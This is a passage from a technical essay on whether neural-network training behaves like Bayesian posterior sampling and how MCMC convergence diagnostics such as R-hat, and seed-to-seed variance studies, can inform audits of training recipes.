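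Mandt and colleagues assume that the noise is Gaussian with constant covariance, the steps are small, and the loss is quadratic near the point where the weights settle. Their predictions held up well in linear and logistic regression. Even when the assumptions hold, the result covers only the region around one minimum, because the time needed to escape typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding loss barrier. They also argue that no sampler of this kind can produce more than about one useful draw per pass through the data. If that carries over to language models, a model that reads most of its pretraining text once would supply about one useful draw, even if training were a perfect sampler.

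Mingard and colleagues compared the outcomes of complete training runs, so they were not restricted to one valley. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits from 10,000 training images. They treated each way of labeling 100 test images as a function, which gave 2^100, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They trained the network a million times with SGD, stopping each run once it classified every training image correctly. To approximate the Bayesian posterior, they drew a million functions from a Gaussian process, which describes the posterior exactly only for infinitely wide networks.

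The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. In both samples, the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian draws. For comparison, Mingard and colleagues sampled from the neural tangent kernel, an idealization of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and very small steps. The functions in ten million of these samples covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs. In this experiment, the Bayesian draws, which involve no optimizer, therefore predicted SGD's outcomes better than an idealized model of the optimizer did.

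This is strong evidence that the architecture and the data largely decide which functions SGD finds, at least for small networks. It is weaker evidence that SGD's probabilities match the posterior's. For common functions, the two typically agreed to within a factor of ten, so a function with a posterior probability of 1% might turn up in 0.2% of training runs or in 5%. The test was also fairly easy to pass in one respect. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were nearly independent and that some images were much harder than others. Two procedures that tend to misclassify the same few images will produce much the same list of common functions.

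The more recent *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) reaches a qualified version of the same conclusion. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the weights move more slowly than ordinary random motion would predict. In this theory, SGD settles locally into a distorted version of the posterior that gives extra probability to regions SGD can easily reach. Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested this by training many identical small networks on "two moons", a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, and sorting the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured one cluster more than the approximate posterior did. After a correction for accessibility, the two distributions were almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero would be a perfect match). However, they chose the scale of the correction by checking how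 well the theory then fitted the SGD runs. The theory also assumes that training reaches an approximate steady state, and it does not cover Adam, the type of optimizer used to train most language models.

Theorists often assume Langevin dynamics, a noisy version of gradient descent that samples from a known distribution. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out that the discrete-step Langevin update has the same form as SGD, except that its noise is independent and Gaussian instead of coming from the choice of batch. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) uses Langevin dynamics mainly because its long-run distribution has a known formula. That is a sensible mathematical reason, but it gives an auditor no evidence about real training runs.

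Comparisons of test accuracy give mixed results on whether SGD finds weights that generalize better than typical low-loss weights. Pakman and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which, for many models, typical low-loss weights generalized as well as highly optimized SGD solutions or better. In Pakman and colleagues' own experiments, the advantage of SGD shrank as the data grew, but it shrank less in a network with a wider hidden layer. With 600 images of handwritten digits, the advantage was still 10.2 percentage points in the wider network, compared with 6.7 in the narrower one. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that randomly drawn weights that fit the data become no better than chance as width grows, but that in the linear case they become perfect as depth grows. Even equal accuracy would not show that two procedures sample from the same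 distribution, because two sets of networks can both average 90% and make different mistakes.

### Evidence against

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) argue that training real networks probably does not sample from the posterior. Even Langevin dynamics, which would sample from it in principle, would take unrealistically long to mix, and popular optimizers do not spread their solutions within a single valley as the posterior would. They find it more plausible that training distributes runs fairly between valleys, even if not within them. The chance of ending in a low-loss region would then be proportional to how much of the prior lies in the surrounding neighbourhood.

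Nobody can check such claims at scale by drawing weights at random. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random initialization has about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained network.

Another objection is that SGD's noise differs from the noise in Langevin dynamics. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* shows that SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics if its noise were the same in every direction and at every location. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that real SGD noise varies with both direction and location, and that the loss of a neural network is highly degenerate, which breaks the quadratic approximation as well. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) proves that an equation modeling SGD has steady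 states, but they do not in general have the form e^(−L).

The steady state may not be an equilibrium. At equilibrium, a system moves between any two states equally often in each direction, a condition called detailed balance. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, explains that SGD can violate this condition, so that the weights keep circulating after the loss has levelled off. Circulation alone would not invalidate R-hat, which only needs each chain to have a stable long-run distribution, but it does mean that an auditor can no longer work out that distribution from the loss function. An MCMC analyst can write down the target's density at any point, at least up to a constant, whereas an auditor of SGD generally cannot do this for the distribution of the weights.

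Purpose-built samplers also have trouble with neural networks. Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019) found in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* that chains had difficulty converging in a fixed sampling time even with fewer than a hundred parameters, although the unconverged chains still gave accurate predictions. Ordinary training is not designed as a sampler, so it is unlikely to reach the full posterior over weights more reliably.

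On balance, the Bayesian picture is a useful first approximation to which functions small networks learn, but a poor basis for exact probabilities. It is even less clear how well it applies to language models. Mingard et al. and Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with a posterior only on small classification tasks. A language model also goes through several stages of training with different losses, so it is not obvious which posterior the finished model would be drawn from.

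### What frequencies across seeds mean

If training sampled from the posterior, the share of runs that end in a given mode would estimate that mode's posterior probability. When MCMC chains cannot cross between modes, the share of chains in each mode does not estimate its posterior probability, and statisticians warn against treating it as if it did.

*Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* (Yao, Vehtari and Gelman, 2020) gives an example with 30 data points, drawn from a mixture with two-thirds of its weight around 5 and one-third around −5. The model knows the proportions but has to estimate the two centres. One mode of the posterior correctly puts the larger group at 5, and another wrongly puts it at −5. Four of eight chains got stuck in the wrong mode, even though it holds far less than half of the posterior. Suppose the data split 20 to 10, as one would expect. In the wrong mode,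 each of the 20 points near 5 is half as probable as in the right one, and each of the 10 points near −5 is twice as probable. The right mode is therefore 2^(20−10), or 1,024, times as probable, which leaves the wrong mode with about 0.1% of the posterior.

Starting points explain the discrepancy. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes the same effect in a very small neural network whose solutions form polygons. Most chains started among the pentagons and rarely left. Only one of these chains found the hexagons, which had lower loss. The share of hexagons in the sample depended mostly on how many chains had started as hexagons. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) likewise caution in *The MCMC convergence graph* that the share of chains in a group depends on the initialization, the sampler and the shape of the posterior, so it does not measure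 the group's posterior weight.

For an auditor who wants to know what a recipe produces, the same dependence on starting points is harmless, because the recipe includes the distribution of starting points. In the made-up landscape with valleys A and B, the 80% share of runs ending in A was wrong as an estimate of the posterior, but it is the correct share for the seed population. If 8 of 10 runs with new seeds end in A, then 80% is an estimate of that share, with the usual sampling error for a proportion. Each finished run is one independent draw from the seed population, so the auditor does not need a warmup and no run has to cross between valleys.

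False convergence also becomes less of a threat. MCMC chains that all start at one peak can miss another peak that holds half the probability, no matter how many chains are run. But if half of a recipe's runs have some property, ten independent seeds will all lack it in only about one audit in a thousand. Ten seeds can still miss rare outcomes, and the only direct remedy is to run more seeds.

The difference affects what an auditor should do with an unusual run. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes a model in which some chains got stuck in minor modes. The analysts worked out how these modes arose, showed that they held a negligible share of the probability, and focused on the main mode. This was good practice for them, but an auditor who did the same with seeds would discard evidence, because the developer might have released a network that one seed in ten produces, however little posterior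 probability it has.

Frequencies have this simple meaning only if the auditor draws seeds as the recipe does and keeps all the results. Mingard and colleagues discarded runs that failed to fit the training data within a set number of steps, so their frequencies describe only successful runs. Developers may select more heavily. Suppose 20% of a recipe's networks have a hidden flaw, and the developer trains five and releases the one with the best benchmark score. If the flaw is unrelated to the score, the released network has a 20% chance of having it. If flawed networks always score higher, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Because the released network is the best of five, the auditor has to repeat the selection as well as the training.

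Whether SGD follows the Bayesian posterior still matters for behaviour too rare to appear in any practical number of runs. If SGD followed the posterior closely, an auditor could calculate the probability of a rare function without training a network that computes it. Mingard and colleagues calculated such probabilities under the posterior and found that they range over hundreds of orders of magnitude. But a million SGD runs gave them no comparison data for functions with high test error, so they could only conjecture that SGD follows the same pattern there.

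## Comparing networks by weights or by outputs

An auditor can compare several trained networks in weight space, parameter by parameter, or in function space, by their outputs on chosen inputs. The auditor can compute R-hat for a weight or for an output, and the two results can differ greatly because many settings of the weights produce exactly the same outputs.

### Many settings of the weights, one function

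Hidden neurons are the units between a network's inputs and its outputs. Suppose someone exchanges two hidden neurons in the same layer and moves all their incoming and outgoing weights along with them. The next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order, so every output stays the same. A layer of H neurons has H! orderings. If the neurons use the tanh function, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron also changes nothing. For each hidden layer, one solution therefore has

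H! × 2^H

equivalent copies. Two layers of 64 neurons give more than 10²¹⁶. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, cite a figure above 10²⁰⁰ even for small Bayesian neural networks, which have a posterior distribution over their weights instead of one fixed setting. The copies are equally likely under the usual priors. Papamarkou and colleagues point out that chains get trapped at one copy, and that any time they spend reaching another is wasted because it represents the same solution.

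A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows the effect on R-hat. Its output is

f(x) = tanh(w₁x) + tanh(w₂x)

Suppose a network fits the data best when one weight is 1 and the other is 3. The posterior then has modes at (1, 3) and (3, 1). Two chains of 1,000 draws settle at the first mode and two at the second, and each weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each chain. For w₁, the chain means are 1, 1, 3 and 3, so the variance between them, B/N, is 1.33, while the average variance within chains, W, is 0.01.

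| Quantity | Mean in chains 1 and 2 | Mean in chains 3 and 4 | R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 3 | 11.6 |
| w₂ | 3 | 1 | 11.6 |
| Output at x = 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.0 |

Each chain has missed half of the posterior. *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling* (Egéa, Gu and colleagues, 2026) approximates a multimodal distribution with one bell curve per mode, weighted by the mode's height and width. The two modes here have the same height and width, so they get equal weight. But the half that each chain missed contains no new functions, so missing it does not change the predictions.

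Training runs have the same problem. If two runs learned exactly the same function with two layers of 16 tanh neurons, the chance that their neurons would have the same order and signs is about 1 in 2 × 10³⁶. In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) looked at networks trained with SGD for correlations between the channels of a convolutional layer (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image). They found none, but they note that their method could not have found such structure inside a network. Reordering the channels leaves the function unchanged, so channel 5 in one run need not correspond to channel 5 in the next. Researchers can partly undo the reordering by matching neurons before they compare weights.

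Some symmetries are continuous. The ReLU function returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so in a network w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change the output. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (2, 2) and (4, 1) therefore give the same function. But under a standard normal prior on each weight, the second has about 1% (e^(−4.5)) of the density of the first. As a result, the posterior over weights assigns different densities to networks that no behavioural test could tell apart.

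### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a large scale

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried to sample the posterior of realistic networks as accurately as they could, however much computation it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the current weights as the position of a particle on the loss landscape. It gives the particle a random push, computes its motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point, as in the simplest form of MCMC. They used full-batch gradients, computed on all the training data at every step, because noise from small batches would have changed the long-run distribution.

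They ran three chains on each of two main tasks, using 512 TPUs, Google's processors for neural networks. In CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network sorts small photographs into ten classes, and in IMDB, a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative. On CIFAR-10, they discarded 50 draws from each chain and kept 240. Each draw took 70,248 steps and roughly an hour. The whole experiment used as much computation as 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for the ordinary training runs.

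Izmailov and colleagues changed the standard recipe slightly. They left out data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, because it leaves the likelihood without a clear meaning. They also replaced batch normalization, a common component that makes a network's output for one training example depend on other examples.

Izmailov and colleagues measured mixing in function space by computing R-hat on the probability that each sampled network assigned to each possible label for each test example. About 91% of the values for CIFAR-10 and 98% for IMDB were below 1.1. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and ten labels, so the other 9% is about 9,000 probabilities. R-hat was also small for most weights, but it was very large for some, so the chains had clearly sampled from different distributions in weight space.

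Two more results suggested that a single chain explored widely. For the same total computation, two or three chains predicted only slightly better than one. In a plot of the posterior on the plane through three draws from one CIFAR-10 chain, the draws appeared to sit on three isolated peaks. An HMC chain is extremely unlikely to jump between truly isolated peaks, so paths outside that plane presumably connect them. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior has connected regions whose networks make varied predictions.

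One chain's average prediction gave the same top label as the average of the other two chains for 94.0% of the test images and 86.0% of the images with added corruption.

### Accurate sampling and corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues got their least expected result when they tested the networks on corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C, using 16 kinds of corruption at five strengths. They compared HMC with one network trained by SGD, an ensemble of 50 such networks whose predictions they averaged, and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a less exact sampler that needs less computation.

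| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images | Same top label as HMC, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (one chain against the others) |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Ensemble of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |

HMC's accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower on the corrupted images than on the clean ones, while the single SGD network's was 12 points lower. The two were equally accurate on average across the corrupted images, but when the corruption was strong, the single SGD network did better than the combined predictions of 720 HMC draws.

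Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the effect with a small network that classified handwritten digits. With strong noise on the test images, the SGD network classified nearly 60% correctly, while a typical HMC draw classified only about 20% correctly. They attribute this to individual HMC draws fitting the training data less well than an SGD solution does. Averaging many draws makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. When they sampled at a temperature of 0.001, which keeps the chain close to the lowest losses, HMC performed about as well as SGD.

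Another explanation involves weights that the training data don't constrain. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that a weight keeps its full prior variance in the posterior if its input is always zero in training, as a corner pixel can be in images of handwritten digits. If 100 such pixels feed a neuron through weights that each have a standard deviation of 0.1, turning them all from 0 to 1 shifts the neuron's input by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The same change has less effect after ordinary training, which usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks unused weights towards zero. Arnstad and colleagues used a prior that lets the sampler set weights to exactly zero, and found that the resulting networks can be more robust to input noise than networks that keep every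 weight. This supports the explanation, at least for data with uninformative inputs.

These results weaken the case for treating the posterior as the standard for trained networks. An auditor who scored the networks in the table by their agreement with HMC would have penalized the ensemble for predictions that held up better under corruption. A departure from the posterior is a difference between two populations, and the auditor still has to find out whether that difference is harmful.

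The posterior also depends on the prior and the likelihood, either of which may be wrong. Fortuin and colleagues argue that if both were accurate and the sampling worked, temperature 1 should be optimal. Several studies have instead found that "cold" posteriors, with a temperature below 1, predict better. Priors that allow more large weights removed this effect in Fortuin and colleagues' fully connected networks, which suggests that the usual Gaussian prior caused it there. In their residual networks, however, a prior that improved accuracy also slightly increased the effect. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the effect to data augmentation, and found that temperature 1 gave the best accuracy on IMDB. Because these findings disagree, an auditor has no obvious posterior to use as the standard.

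### Objections to the convergence evidence

Users of Stan, a widely used MCMC program, discussed the HMC experiment in a forum thread, *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* Many were surprised that it worked, because they expected label switching alone (the reordering of equivalent neurons) to leave the chains at different modes.

One user objected that 1.1 is a loose threshold, given that Stan's documentation recommends 1.05 and Vehtari and colleagues recommend 1.01. The gap is smaller than it looks because the two sides used different formulas. The version that Izmailov and colleagues describe has no square root and includes a correction for the number of chains:

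R-hat = (M + 1)/M × V/W − (N − 1)/(MN)

With three chains of 240 draws, a value of 1.1 corresponds to V/W = 1.074, whose square root is about 1.04. Their threshold was therefore slightly stricter than Stan's but looser than 1.01.

Even so, it allows differences that could matter. Suppose successive networks in each chain make very confident predictions but often disagree about a particular film review, so that the probability of "positive" jumps between nearly 0 and nearly 1. The variance within a chain is then close to 0.25. If the three chains have average probabilities of 0.37, 0.50 and 0.63, R-hat by this formula is about 1.09, which passes. Yet the first chain's average prediction is negative and the third's is positive. The example is plausible, because Izmailov and colleagues show CIFAR-10 images for which successive draws put the probability of the correct label near 1 and then near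 0.

The forum user also noted that some large values would be likely even if the chains had converged, because the chains were short and there were so many quantities to test. The user still thought the overall pattern pointed to incomplete convergence.

A more basic objection was that a good R-hat does not show that the chains explored the whole posterior. Izmailov and colleagues say in their paper that regions their method never reached could hold most of the probability. Comparing outputs instead of weights does not solve this problem, because if all three chains missed the same kind of function, their outputs would still agree.

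Small R-hat values for individual weights are also weak evidence that the chains explored the solutions well. Another participant in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* pointed out that a weight with no effect on the network's output follows the prior, so it looks the same in every chain. Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights had a posterior spread close to that of the prior, so many of the small R-hat values may come from weights like this.

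Matthew Hoffman, one of the paper's authors, joined the discussion and largely agreed with the criticisms. He described R-hat as only a screen and explained that it can be made to give a misleadingly good result by randomly reordering the neurons after each draw. This is a legitimate MCMC move because it leaves the posterior density unchanged. In the two-neuron network, w₁ would then alternate between 1 and 3 in every chain. All the chain means would be close to 2, W would rise from 0.01 to about 1, and R-hat for the weights would drop from 11.6 to 1, even though the sample would contain the same set of functions as before.

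Because 9% of the CIFAR-10 output values failed, Hoffman also concluded that the chains had found different functions. If equivalent orderings had been the only obstacle, R-hat would have been poor for weights but good for every output. Hoffman was still unsure whether anyone had obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite-width neural network, but thought the task looked much less hopeless than it had a few years earlier.

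### Differences between layers

Sommer and colleagues studied smaller networks, with up to seven layers and 64 hidden neurons, on standard regression problems. They ran up to 12 chains per network with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a self-tuning form of HMC, and examined each layer separately.

Sommer and colleagues plotted the draws of pairs of weights from ten chains in a seven-layer network. In the first layer the chains stayed in separate clusters. In the middle layers the draws spread out and overlapped, and in the output layer they concentrated again. The researchers conjecture that neurons next to the inputs have little freedom because each is tied to particular features of the data, while neurons in the middle can exchange roles gradually as long as the final output stays in the right range. If so, representing the predictions may take far fewer chains than there are equivalent modes. Performance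 improved with more chains, but the results were already good with 12. They also cite an earlier study with more than 1,200 chains in which the gains levelled off early.

This pattern makes an average R-hat misleading. The variance within each chain grows in the deeper layers, which lowers R-hat there. If a network has 100 first-layer weights with an R-hat of 3 and 2,900 other weights with an R-hat of 1.01, the average is 1.08. That is below the old threshold of 1.1, even though no weight in the first layer has mixed. Sommer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting weight diagnostics layer by layer.

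### When disagreement between chains is useful

Sommer and colleagues also question whether chains ought to agree in their outputs. They checked whether their networks were calibrated, meaning that a 90% prediction interval contains the true value about 90% of the time. With few chains, the intervals were too narrow. As they added chains, coverage came close to the stated level, even though the chains differed substantially in function space.

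This can happen when each chain is too confident in a different way. Suppose half the chains predict a value near 3 and half predict a value near 5, all with narrow intervals. If the truth is near 3 in half of such cases and near 5 in the other half, any one chain's interval misses half the time, but an interval based on all the draws covers both values. R-hat for this prediction would be large, so requiring it to be near 1 would mean rejecting a well-calibrated model.

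The choice of output also affected R-hat. An analyst can compute R-hat on an overall score for each sampled network instead of on separate predictions. R-hat was fairly close to 1.1 when the score was the size of the network's errors, but often considerably worse when the score was based on the probability the network gave to the correct answers. Networks from different chains can make errors of similar size but differ in how uncertain their predictions are.

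Because of this, Sommer and colleagues assess each chain separately. Their chain-wise R-hat cuts a chain into κ equal pieces and applies the split-chain method to them. They suggest κ = 4, and found values near or below 1.1 for models that were accurate and well calibrated. In the two-neuron network, every chain would score about 1, whichever mode it had settled in. However, a chain that never leaves one mode can also pass this check, as it can with Vats and Knudson's single-chain version of R-hat.

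For function space they propose a cumulative predictive score. After l draws from a chain, it is

LPPD_l = (1/n) Σᵢ log[ (1/l) Σⱼ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θⱼ) ]

where i runs over the n test examples and j over the first l draws. LPPD stands for log posterior predictive density. For each test example, the analyst averages the probability that the draws so far have given to the true answer, takes the logarithm, and then averages over the examples. If there is one test example and three successive draws give the true answer probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the running averages are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the scores are −1.61, −0.92 and −0.92. The chain counts as settled once its latest score differs from the average of the previous few by less than a tolerance that the analyst sets.

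In the experiments, most chains' scores settled after a few draws, but at different levels, especially on the two largest datasets. The level of a chain's score matters as much as its flatness, because a stuck chain's score is also flat. In networks with ReLU neurons, Sommer and colleagues saw many chains get stuck almost at once, and these chains often predicted worse than a simple linear model. For most of their diagnostics, they included only chains that beat the linear model. At least ten of the twelve chains did so in the two-layer tanh networks. They avoided stuck chains by starting the sampler from networks they had already trained.

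A Bayesian analyst averages the predictions of all the chains, so their differences help to express uncertainty. But a developer usually releases one network, so users never see the average. On one dataset of concrete strength, a single randomly chosen draw had an average error of 0.554, compared with 0.258 for all the draws combined. Likewise, an auditor who found good calibration across ten seeds would learn little about any one of the ten networks. The auditor should report disagreement between runs as a finding about the training recipe, even when the runs work well as a group.

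### A recent case of mixing in outputs only

Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) report a case in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* where the outputs passed convergence checks but the weights did not. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 neurons on a simulated problem with ten inputs, only five of which mattered. They compared four priors, each with 100, 200 and 500 examples, for a total of twelve combinations. To check convergence, they ran four chains, each with 5,000 warmup steps and 2,000 retained draws.

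The largest R-hat for the network's outputs was 1.009 or less in eleven of the twelve combinations, which meets the strict 1.01 threshold, and 1.021 in the other. The diagnostics for the parameters were generally worse, particularly with the two priors the paper proposes. With one of these priors and 100 examples, the median effective sample size was 0.24 per draw, compared with 0.90 for a Gaussian prior. The divergence rate was 0.59, compared with 0.004 for the Gaussian prior. Divergences are steps where the sampler's computed motion goes badly wrong, often because the posterior is sharply curved. Yet the largest output R-hat for the same proposed prior and 100 examples was only 1.005.

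Arnstad and colleagues then tried smaller steps, longer trajectories and other changes to the sampler. These changes generally improved the diagnostics for the weights but did not appreciably change the predictions. They conclude that the poor diagnostic values mostly reflect equivalent modes and the awkward shape of the posterior, and do not show that their method is faulty.

The unchanged predictions are good evidence for that view, but equivalent modes cannot explain divergences. Reordering neurons produces a high R-hat for the weights, but the posterior has the same shape around every copy. In the eight-schools example, R-hat also passed even though sampler-specific checks showed that all four chains had explored one region badly. Arnstad and colleagues themselves cite earlier work that found that poor convergence in the weights can leave predictions accurate but make the uncertainty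 estimates unreliable. A good R-hat for outputs therefore justifies ignoring differences in neuron order, but it does not justify ignoring divergences or other sampler warnings.

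## Agreement on test data and disagreement on other inputs

In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the chains agreed on the output but disagreed on the weights. An analyst who reported the weights after checking R-hat only for the output would get a wrong answer without warning. Vehtari and colleagues point out that chains may also agree on the centre of a distribution before they agree on its tails, so they advise anyone who reports an extreme quantile to check convergence for that quantile.

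Test accuracy can mislead in the same way when the inputs that matter are missing from the test set.

### Early evidence

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On the standard test for this task, MNLI, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also tended to make the same mistakes. All 100 answered the same 6,526 of the 9,815 questions correctly and the same 526 incorrectly.

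McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies only on shared words will predict that it does.

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 points |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |
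| HANS, added prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 points |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 point |

Noise in the test cannot explain a standard deviation of 17 points. Even with only 100 sentences in that category, chance would account for about 4 points. But an auditor who looked only at the passive sentences would have concluded that the runs behaved alike. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the loss has many minima that training is equally likely to reach, and that repeating the pretraining as well might widen the spread.

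*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper contrasts this with a structural failure, in which the training data reward a shortcut. For instance, if doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, a network does better by looking for ink, and every run should learn to do so. One run is then enough to find the fault, whereas different runs of an underspecified pipeline can have different faults.

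One study trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary test set barely predicted which networks would do well on the altered images. More pretraining did not remove this variation. When a larger model pretrained on far more images was fine-tuned 30 times, the standard deviation was again 0.1 points on the ordinary test set, but 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

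D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. They compared the spread of accuracy among the 50 networks with the spread they would expect if errors fell at random. Chance would rarely produce a spread as large as the one they saw on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings (p = 0.002), but it could easily produce the spread on ordinary ImageNet images (p = 0.203). A test of ten skin-condition classifiers was less conclusive. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, and two types stood out. For one, with 437 images, sampling noise could explain the variation (p = 0.29). For the other, with 798 images, the p-value was 0.03, which is weak evidence after testing several groups.

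Their language experiment used the design that the section on R-hat recommended for separating two stages of training. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They also measured how closely each network's associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics, and this correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. For each measure they report an F statistic, which is B/W with pretrained copies in place of chains. It converts directly to R-hat:

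R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + F/N)

With N = 20, the F of 7.9 for the gender correlation gives an R-hat of 1.16, and the F of 49 for accuracy gives an R-hat of 1.84. Accuracy has the larger R-hat even though it varied by only half a percentage point. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy, so tiny differences between pretrained copies looked large by comparison. An auditor therefore needs the size of a difference in the original units as well as the ratio.

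*The MultiBERTs* (2021) later found a similar effect of pretraining on gender bias in pronoun resolution. Averages of five fine-tuning runs from the same pretraining seed had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages of five random runs, so roughly four-fifths of the variance came from pretraining.

### Lucky seeds and finite test sets

A difference in test scores does not always reflect a real difference between networks. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test score, more than the usual gap between the top two methods on this benchmark.

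Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other, but they hardly did. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second. A developer who trained many networks and kept the one with the highest score would have gained almost nothing on new images.

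This happens because each run makes its own mistakes on borderline images, almost independently from one image to the next. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. A run that gets more of these borderline images right scores higher, but that advantage may not carry over to a new test set with different borderline images.

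This suggests a way to remove the noise. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If errors are independent, the variance of the test-set error between runs is the sum of the variances for single images, divided by n²:

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

If some runs are better overall, their errors on different images rise and fall together, and the observed variance exceeds this amount. Jordan proves that the excess, slightly rescaled, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true error, meaning the error on an unlimited supply of similar images:

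true variance = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would have given about 0.145. Subtracting the squares leaves a variance of 0.0012, or a standard deviation of about 0.034 points (Jordan's unrounded figure is 0.033). More than 90% of the observed variance was therefore noise from the finite test set.

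Jordan also explains why the noise is unavoidable. Groups of networks trained with the same recipe tend to be calibrated. If 30% of the runs label certain images "cat", about 30% of those images are cats. The runs must then disagree about these images, and their scores on any finite test set will differ. For a task with two classes, this implies a test-set variance of about err/(2n), where err is the average error rate and n is the number of test images. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points. An auditor can calculate this after a single training run.

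The source of randomness made little difference once training was long enough. Varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when data order and image augmentation also varied. Even multiplying one weight by 1.001 at the start produced almost as much disagreement between predictions as a new seed. However, Apicella and colleagues found that the source mattered for their small networks on tabular data. An auditor should therefore still vary every source of randomness in the training recipe.

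### Where Jordan's result stops

Jordan's main result is about average accuracy when training is stable and the test images resemble the training images. Changing the measure or either condition can change the conclusion.

Some training is unstable even on familiar data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. After the correction, the standard deviation fell from 0.80 to 0.21 points for the smaller model but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the larger one, so some of the larger model's seeds really did produce better networks than others. The choice of measure also affects how much of the variation is noise. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimates that the validation loss of a 50-million-parameter language model had a standard deviation of 0.0027 across seeds, of which the finite validation set contributed 0.00063. Subtracting the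 variances leaves a standard deviation of 0.0026, so noise accounts for only about 5% of the variance.

Networks with equal average accuracy can also behave differently on individual inputs. On CIFAR-10, two long-trained networks with different seeds gave different labels to about 5% of the test images. Such disagreement may be harmless when errors are spread over many ordinary inputs, but an attacker who finds one prompt that works against a released model can use it repeatedly.

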